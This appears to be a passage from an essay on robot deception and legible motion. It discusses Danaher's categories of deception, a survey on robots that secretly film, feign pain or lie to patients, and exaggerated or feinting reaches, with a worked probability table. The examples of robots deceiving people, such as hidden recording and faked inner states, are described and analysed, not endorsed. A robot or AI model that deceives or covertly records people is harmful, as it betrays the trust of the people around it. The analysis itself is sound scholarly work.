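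Danaher argues that we should always ask whose motives a robot's signals serve, and compares the robot to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who courts Roxane with letters that Cyrano wrote. A delivery robot may make its path clear to help pedestrians, but its owner could also have it exaggerate how committed it is to the middle of the pavement, so that people get out of its way and deliveries arrive sooner. If the robot really will hold its course, the signal is true, well calibrated and open, yet it still serves the owner and puts the pedestrian at a disadvantage. The remedy would be a rule about who gives way, because the signal is already honest.

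Danaher also sorts robot deception by subject. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, pretend to have an ability or inner state that it lacks, or conceal one that it has. He considers concealment the most serious and calls it a form of betrayal. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording.

People's judgements seem to follow a similar order. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) describes a study led by Andres Rosero in which 498 people each read about one of three robots: a cleaning robot that secretly filmed, a shop robot that pretended to feel pain, or a care robot that lied to spare a patient's feelings. People disapproved most of the secret filming and least of the lie to the patient. The scenarios differed in motive as well as in the kind of deception, since only the care robot's lie was meant to protect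 someone. The participants also did not interact with a robot.

A feint belongs to two of Danaher's categories because it conceals the robot's real goal and displays one it does not have. His ranking would therefore place it among the worst things a robot could do, but the bottle game suggests an exception, since people who lost trust in the robot still accepted that it had played by the rules. Concealing a goal from an opponent breaks no expectation once both sides know they are competing. This supports Danaher's view that deception depends on the norms people attach to a signal.

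Danaher is more lenient about robots that display inner states. He quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle's objection that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". He replies that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, so a display is not false merely because a robot produces it. It becomes deceptive if it conflicts with the rest of the robot's behaviour. By this standard, a robot's shiver as it approaches an object is honest if the robot also keeps its distance from the object, and the staged failure to lift a cup is honest if the robot does not lift the same cup a minute later.

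This works reasonably well for a household robot that someone sees every day. It offers little protection to a pedestrian, who has a few seconds to judge an unfamiliar car and can't watch it long enough to learn whether its behaviour is consistent. In such brief encounters, someone else has to check beforehand, such as a regulator who compares how often cars signal that they will yield with how often they actually yield.

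### Courtesy or exploitation

Dragan and Srinivasa's comparison with handwriting presents legible motion as a courtesy, in which the robot takes a longer path so that the person learns something true sooner. People do the same for each other. Pezzulo and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people had to grasp a bottle-shaped object together, either at the top or at the bottom, and only one of them knew which. The informed partner raised their hand more than usual when reaching for the top and lowered it more when reaching for the bottom. In an earlier study by Pezzulo and Dindo, the informed partner stopped signalling once the other person was less uncertain.

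People can use timing in the same way. Movements normally take longer when the target is smaller or farther away, a regularity known as Fitts's law. Schmitz and Knoblich report that people who knew more than their partner spontaneously broke this pattern to inform that partner. Adults also stretch their vowels when they talk to infants, and speakers articulate more carefully in a noisy room. Stretching "house" into "hoooouse" makes the word easier to learn without misleading the listener about houses.

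The tea study supports this view, since people recognised the right cup sooner and most preferred the legible reach. But extra effort does not make a signal honest, since the feint in the bottle example misleads people and takes an even longer path than the legible reach. Legible motion can also burden people as well as the robot, by slowing down a person steering with a joystick or confusing people it was not planned for.

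The opposing argument is that a robot can mislead people even when the belief it produces is true. People who expect efficient motion take the hand's position as a sign of where it needs to go, but a planner chose that position because they would read it that way. They reach the right answer from the false premise that the motion is efficient. On this view, the swing and the feint exploit the same assumption and differ only in that the swing points toward the robot's actual goal.

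Comments from the tea study give this argument some support. People who called the legible reach "efficient" had apparently learned which cup the arm was reaching for without recognising the movement as a signal. A wrong belief about how the arm moves could cause problems later, because someone who thinks HERB always has to swing out may stand in the way when it reaches straight for a cup with no other cup nearby.

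A calculation for two bottles suggests that exaggeration keeps its meaning even after people expect it, although the argument also implies that it would not. Suppose the hand's position halfway through a reach varies around a usual point with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a person sees the hand 1.5 units to the right of that point.

| What the person expects of this robot | Usual position when it wants the right-hand bottle | Probability they give the right-hand bottle |
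|---|---|---|
| Direct reaches | 0.5 | 82% |
| Exaggerated reaches | 1.5 | 99% |
| Feints | −1.5 | 1% |

People who know that the robot exaggerates become more certain of its goal. A feint fails once people know about it, because they become certain that the robot is reaching for the bottle on the left. The exaggerated reach at first relies on people assuming that the robot moves efficiently, but it still works once they stop assuming this, just as a stretched vowel still works when the listener knows why the speaker is stretching it.

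The objection is right that the meaning shifts, and this can cause mistakes when there are more objects. Suppose the planner has overlooked a third bottle at (3, 4). The corner of the legible path, at (1.5, 2), lies on the straight line to that bottle. With path length as the cost, a person who expects direct reaches assigns a probability of 54 per cent to the third bottle and 35 per cent to the true goal. A person who has learned that this arm swings wide may correctly discount the swing. But if the arm then reaches straight for the third bottle, they may discount that too and expect the arm to turn back.

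How people resolve this is an open question, because the studies of reaching arms did not compare participants who were told that the robot exaggerates with participants who were not. The nearest evidence comes from the car that shifted within its lane. Most people could not explain its signal, even though half the participants had learned beforehand that it meant something. Knowing that a movement is a signal may therefore help little unless people also see it used consistently. That is harder when a planner changes the size and direction of its swing with every arrangement of bottles.
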